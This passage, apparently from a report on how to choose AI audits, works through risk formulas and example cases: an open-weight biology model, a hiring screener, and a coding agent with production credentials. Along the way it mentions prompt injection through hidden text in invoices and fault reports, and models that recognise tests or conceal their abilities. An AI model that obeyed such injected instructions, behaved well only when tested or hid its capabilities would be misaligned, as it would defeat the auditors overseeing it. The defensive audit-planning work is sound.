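The headings help an auditor notice combinations. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a developer's. An ordinary user may be unable to remove a model's safeguards, but a professional team can do it once and publish the altered copy for everyone. An auditor who assessed each group separately would miss this route. The capabilities most worth testing are usually the "bottleneck" capabilities that Tse and colleagues emphasize, whose presence or absence most affects whether the harm can occur.

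In their scheme, a model crosses a risk threshold when the first three factors together exceed what society can absorb. They recommend an overall judgement rather than a separate test for each factor, so two careful teams could reach different conclusions from the same facts. Resilience is especially hard to account for with open-weight models, because a model that might be tolerable in a country with strong public health and computer security can also be downloaded everywhere else. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, publishes open-weight models and therefore has an interest in where the thresholds are set.

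A comparison with a threshold also goes out of date. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported in July that no model it tested had crossed the early-warning line for cyber offence. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The next edition (2026) added 17 harder hacking scenarios.

### Turning test scores into estimates of harm

In December 2025, Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published a numerical alternative in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They first choose a scenario, break it into quantities that experts can estimate, and estimate the risk without AI. They then choose tests that could indicate how much AI helps, ask experts to translate the test results into changes in each quantity, and combine the answers.

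The expected yearly harm from cyberattacks is the number of attackers, times the attempts per attacker, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from each success. The figures below are illustrative.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% | 1.5 |
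| Damage per success | £200,000 | £250,000 | 1.25 |
| **Expected damage per year** | **£2 million** | **£7.2 million** | **3.6** |

No single factor rises by more than 60 per cent, but together they more than triple the expected damage. An auditor who looked only at the chance of success would miss most of the increase.

If an attacker has to complete several steps, the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step once the earlier ones have succeeded. For example, if attackers get into a network 40 per cent of the time, then spread through it 25 per cent of the time, then lock the victim's files 20 per cent of the time, 2 per cent of attempts succeed. If either of two independent methods is enough to complete a step, the chance of completing it is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each method works.

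To connect a test score to one of these steps, the researchers rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and select about five. For each task, they ask experts how likely the step is to succeed if that is the hardest task the attacker's AI can reliably solve. Suppose the experts answer 45 per cent for a medium task and 60 per cent for a hard one. If an evaluator then finds that a new model can reliably solve the hard task, the estimated chance of getting into the network rises from 45 to 60 per cent. With the other figures in the right-hand column unchanged, the expected damage rises from £5.4 million to £7.2 million.

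Experts also give the lowest and highest values they consider plausible, and say how confident they are in that range. A computer then draws values from the resulting distributions many times and calculates the damage for each draw, which produces a range of estimates instead of one falsely precise figure.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The best AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of them. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. For all nine, the researchers had a language model make estimates in the role of five different cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked those estimates for implausible values.

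The ransomware scenario allows a direct comparison between the language model's estimates and human ones. The language model's estimates of probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the resulting human and language model estimates of how much AI increased the total risk could differ more than tenfold. The language model also sometimes estimated a lower risk for an AI that could solve a harder task, although that AI could by definition solve the easier tasks too.

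Both benchmarks in the study test technical hacking, but the largest estimated increase from the AI systems of the time was for phishing, which depends on deceiving people. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a suitable benchmark for this. They also advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which is clearly right given a tenfold disagreement.

The method is still useful for choosing audits. Suppose experts disagree about whether there will be 110 or 130 attackers, and whether 2.5 or 12 per cent of attempts will succeed. The first disagreement changes the estimated damage by less than a fifth, and the second by almost a factor of five, so the next test should measure a step that limits how often attempts succeed. Murray and colleagues recommend choosing assessments this way, by how much they could reduce uncertainty about the risk.

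The models' simplifications can also make a risk look too small. For example, the models do not account for more people attempting an attack because it has become easier. The researchers also expect their method to underestimate risks dominated by rare, enormous losses. A sensible compromise is to describe the whole path in words, then attach numbers only to the links people disagree about.

### How much an audit may miss

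Financial auditors have a formula for deciding how thorough their own work must be:

**Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk**

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor reaches a wrong conclusion because a fault went unnoticed. Inherent risk is the chance that the fault arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to catch and correct it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor also misses it.

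The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires auditors of the largest online platforms to consider all three components before choosing their methods. Its definition of audit risk lists the components but includes no instruction to multiply them.

Suppose the software firm claims that its agent ignores hidden text in invoices. The auditor accepts an audit risk of 5 per cent and estimates inherent risk at 0.8 and control risk at 0.5. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5 per cent. If a faulty agent would obey hidden text in one forged invoice in 100, the auditor needs 207 independent trials to have an 87.5 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. If the firm had no useful checks of its own, control risk would be 1, detection risk could be at most 6.25 per cent, and the auditor would need 276 trials.

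The 5 per cent is a share of all the agents, not just those that pass the audit. Of 1,000 such agents, 800 would start with the fault, 400 would still have it after the firm's checks, and the auditor would miss 50. Assuming no false alarms, the auditor would pass those 50 along with the 600 sound ones, so about 7.7 per cent of the agents that passed would be faulty.

All three inputs are hard to justify for AI. An accountant can estimate inherent risk from long records of errors at similar companies, but an AI auditor may find few comparable systems, and a new model can make even those irrelevant. Control risk is difficult to estimate when attackers keep adapting to the controls. As for detection risk, the success rate of Sheshadri and colleagues' automated auditor depended heavily on how they had trained the models it audited, so it is a poor guide to the rate for a commercial model.

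These doubts make a large difference. If inherent risk could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1 and control risk anywhere from 0.25 to 1, the permitted detection risk, which is the share of faults the auditor may miss, ranges from 50 per cent down to 5 per cent.

Multiplication can also mislead if the company and the auditor use similar tests, because the auditor is then more likely to miss a fault that the company missed. The detection risk in the formula has to be the auditor's chance of missing a fault that the company has already missed, which may be much higher than its chance of missing a fault in general.

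An auditor who can't support an estimate of inherent or control risk should set it to 1, so that the company gets no credit for untested safeguards. The European Commission gives similar advice without numbers. It says auditors should combine several methods, including tests of the system itself, where a platform's controls are weak or incomplete.

### An open-weight model and dangerous biology

The numbers in this case and the next two are illustrative. A developer is deciding whether to publish the weights of a new model and fears that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. For that to happen, someone has to obtain a copy without working safeguards, get help from it that they couldn't have got elsewhere, complete the laboratory work and escape detection. The developer should assume that someone will obtain such a copy, so the most useful evidence is about how much the model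 would add to a novice's abilities.

The developer should start with a system evaluation that compares the new model with web search and with open models that people can already download. The evaluators need full access to fine-tune the model and supply it with scientific papers, as a determined user could. If the altered model gives no more help than the existing tools, the developer can probably skip the next audit, which is much more expensive.

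That audit is a controlled study in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills. One group uses the model, and the other uses only existing tools. Because nobody can recall published weights, the developer decides in advance to publish them only if the study can rule out an increase of five percentage points in the success rate. Suppose 8 per cent of each group succeed. With 50 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval would still include an increase of more than ten points. The developer would need about 230 people in each group to rule out a five-point increase.

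This kind of study can't show how many people would attempt an attack. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes work by Righetti, who used historical studies, expert judgement and forecasting to turn capability evaluations into estimates of how likely bioterrorism is and how much damage it would do. Such estimates could help the developer choose the five-point limit, though they depend on guesses about people's intentions.

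The developer can skip an audit of its system for monitoring customers and tests of how often the unaltered model refuses dangerous requests. Good results from either would not justify publishing the weights, since people who download the model can avoid both safeguards. A security audit is also a low priority if the developer is about to publish the weights. It becomes urgent if the study shows a large increase, because the developer will then have to keep the weights secret.

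A developer can also widen access to a model in stages instead of choosing between publishing and withholding it. Tse and colleagues describe how access to GLM-5.3 began with vetted security partners, widened to customers using it over the internet, and ended with publication of the weights. They also warn that small increases in risk add up over successive releases, so the developer should compare each model with a fixed baseline, as the software firm should with its weekly edits.

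### A hiring screener

An employer uses software to score the 10,000 applications it receives each year, and recruiters interview the top 10 per cent. The employer has to decide whether to renew the software's licence and is worried about rejecting qualified older applicants. The harm could start with the training data, the job criteria or the cut-off, and it reaches applicants only if nobody corrects the score.

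A deployment audit should come first because it takes only a day to find out whether recruiters read low-scoring applications. In this case, they never read applications that score below the cut-off. If they read every application and often overruled the software, the auditor would do better to study the recruiters' decisions.

The next step is an impact audit at the cut-off the employer uses. The recruiters interviewed 210 of the 3,000 applicants over 40 (7 per cent) and 790 of the 7,000 younger applicants (11.3 per cent), which gives an impact ratio of 0.62. The employer had agreed to suspend the cut-off if any ratio fell below 0.8, so recruiters now have to read all the applications until someone finds the cause.

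To find out why the software gives older applicants lower scores, the auditor copies 1,000 applications, changing only the dates so that each applicant appears 20 years younger. If the copies score higher, the software is responding to signs of age, and the supplier should open its training data to review. If the scores stay the same, something else is the cause. The software might, for example, reward a certificate that colleges introduced only recently. If the employer requires that certificate, retraining the model wouldn't help, but the employer could drop the requirement.

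Running these tests directly costs more than checking the supplier's own test reports. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* favours checking such evidence, partly because auditors may be less impartial about tests they ran themselves, but accepts that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. Direct testing is the better choice here because the supplier tested its software on other employers' applicants.

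The employer can reject an evaluation of the model's hacking skills and an audit of how well the supplier protects the weights, since neither would affect the renewal. The kind of bias audit New York City requires would not be enough, because it doesn't cover age. The employer also has little use for a numerical risk model, because Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for bias, and the employer can count its rejections instead.

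### A coding agent with production credentials

A software company wants an AI agent to fix faults in its code. The agent would receive credentials for the production systems, the live systems customers use. The company fears that the agent will delete customers' data, either by mistake or because someone has hidden instructions in a fault report. The company must decide how much access to grant.

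An organization that rents a model and is assessing the risk that its agent will delete a database doesn't need a capability evaluation, because a single command can do this and the agent can obviously write it. The organization can also skip a training design audit, because it can't change the model's training. The two factors it can change most easily are the agent's permissions and its own ability to restore lost data.

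The agent would carry out 24,000 tasks a year. The company guesses that the agent would delete something important in one of every 10,000 tasks, and that an incident would cost £150,000 without a working backup and £10,000 with one. A review of past tasks suggests that only 5 per cent require permission to change production data.

| Arrangement | Incidents per year | Cost per incident | Expected cost per year |
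|---|---|---|---|
| Full access, no working backup | 2.4 | £150,000 | £360,000 |
| Full access, working backup | 2.4 | £10,000 | £24,000 |
| Access for 5% of tasks, no working backup | 0.12 | £150,000 | £18,000 |
| Access for 5% of tasks, working backup | 0.12 | £10,000 | £1,200 |

The table assumes that incidents are equally likely in every task that has access. The rate of one in 10,000 is also a guess, and the company would need about 30,000 trials without an incident to show that the true rate is no higher. At £2 a trial, this would cost £60,000. Restricting access and testing the backup would reduce the expected loss much more cheaply, and would still help if the guess were wrong.

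The company should therefore begin with a deployment audit of which tasks need which credentials. Next, in a security audit, staff should try to change production data from the agent's restricted account and then restore a deleted database from the backup. The company can then run a system evaluation of a few hundred trials in a copy of the production systems, focusing on the 5 per cent of tasks that need access and including some with hidden instructions.

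The company agrees beforehand that the agent won't be allowed to change data if the restoration takes longer than an hour or loses any records. The £60,000 evaluation might become worthwhile if the backup failed, the company couldn't repair it soon, and most tasks turned out to need access.

Looking for unexamined links shows that the agent could also leak customers' data if it can read that data and send messages outside the company. The limits on changing data wouldn't prevent this, and the restoration test wouldn't address it because restoring a backup can't undo a leak.

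### When another audit adds little

How much a second audit of the same kind helps after a worrying result depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. If each audit misses 30 per cent of faults and their misses are independent, together they miss only 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3).

Now suppose that 20 of every 100 faults are invisible to both audits. Each audit still misses 30 faults, so it misses ten of the 80 visible ones, or 12.5 per cent. If these misses are independent, neither audit finds 1.25 of the visible faults (0.125 × 0.125 × 80). Including the 20 invisible faults, the two audits together miss about 21 per cent of all faults.

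| Number of audits | Faults missed if all misses are independent | Faults missed if 20% are invisible to every audit |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 30% |
| Two | 9% | 21% |
| Three | 2.7% | 20% |

A weaker audit that uses a different method can therefore be a better choice. If the second audit missed half of all faults, independently of the first, the two together would miss 15 per cent.

Two teams that send forged invoices to the payments agent may both miss the same problem if the agent recognises the tests and behaves unusually well. Capability evaluations have a similar weakness. Murray and colleagues point out that if evaluators fail to draw out a model's full abilities, or the model conceals them, every risk estimate that uses the scores will be too low. A second team with the same access and methods would do little to correct this. Fine-tuning the model might reveal the missed abilities,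 and a deployment audit could limit the damage without measuring those abilities.

Auditors can estimate how much two teams' misses overlap by planting known faults in a copy of the system. If each team misses 30 of 100 planted faults and their misses are independent, both should miss about nine of the same faults. If they share about 21, that is a good reason to spend the next payment on a different kind of audit. The true overlap may be larger, because auditors can plant only the kinds of fault someone has already thought of.
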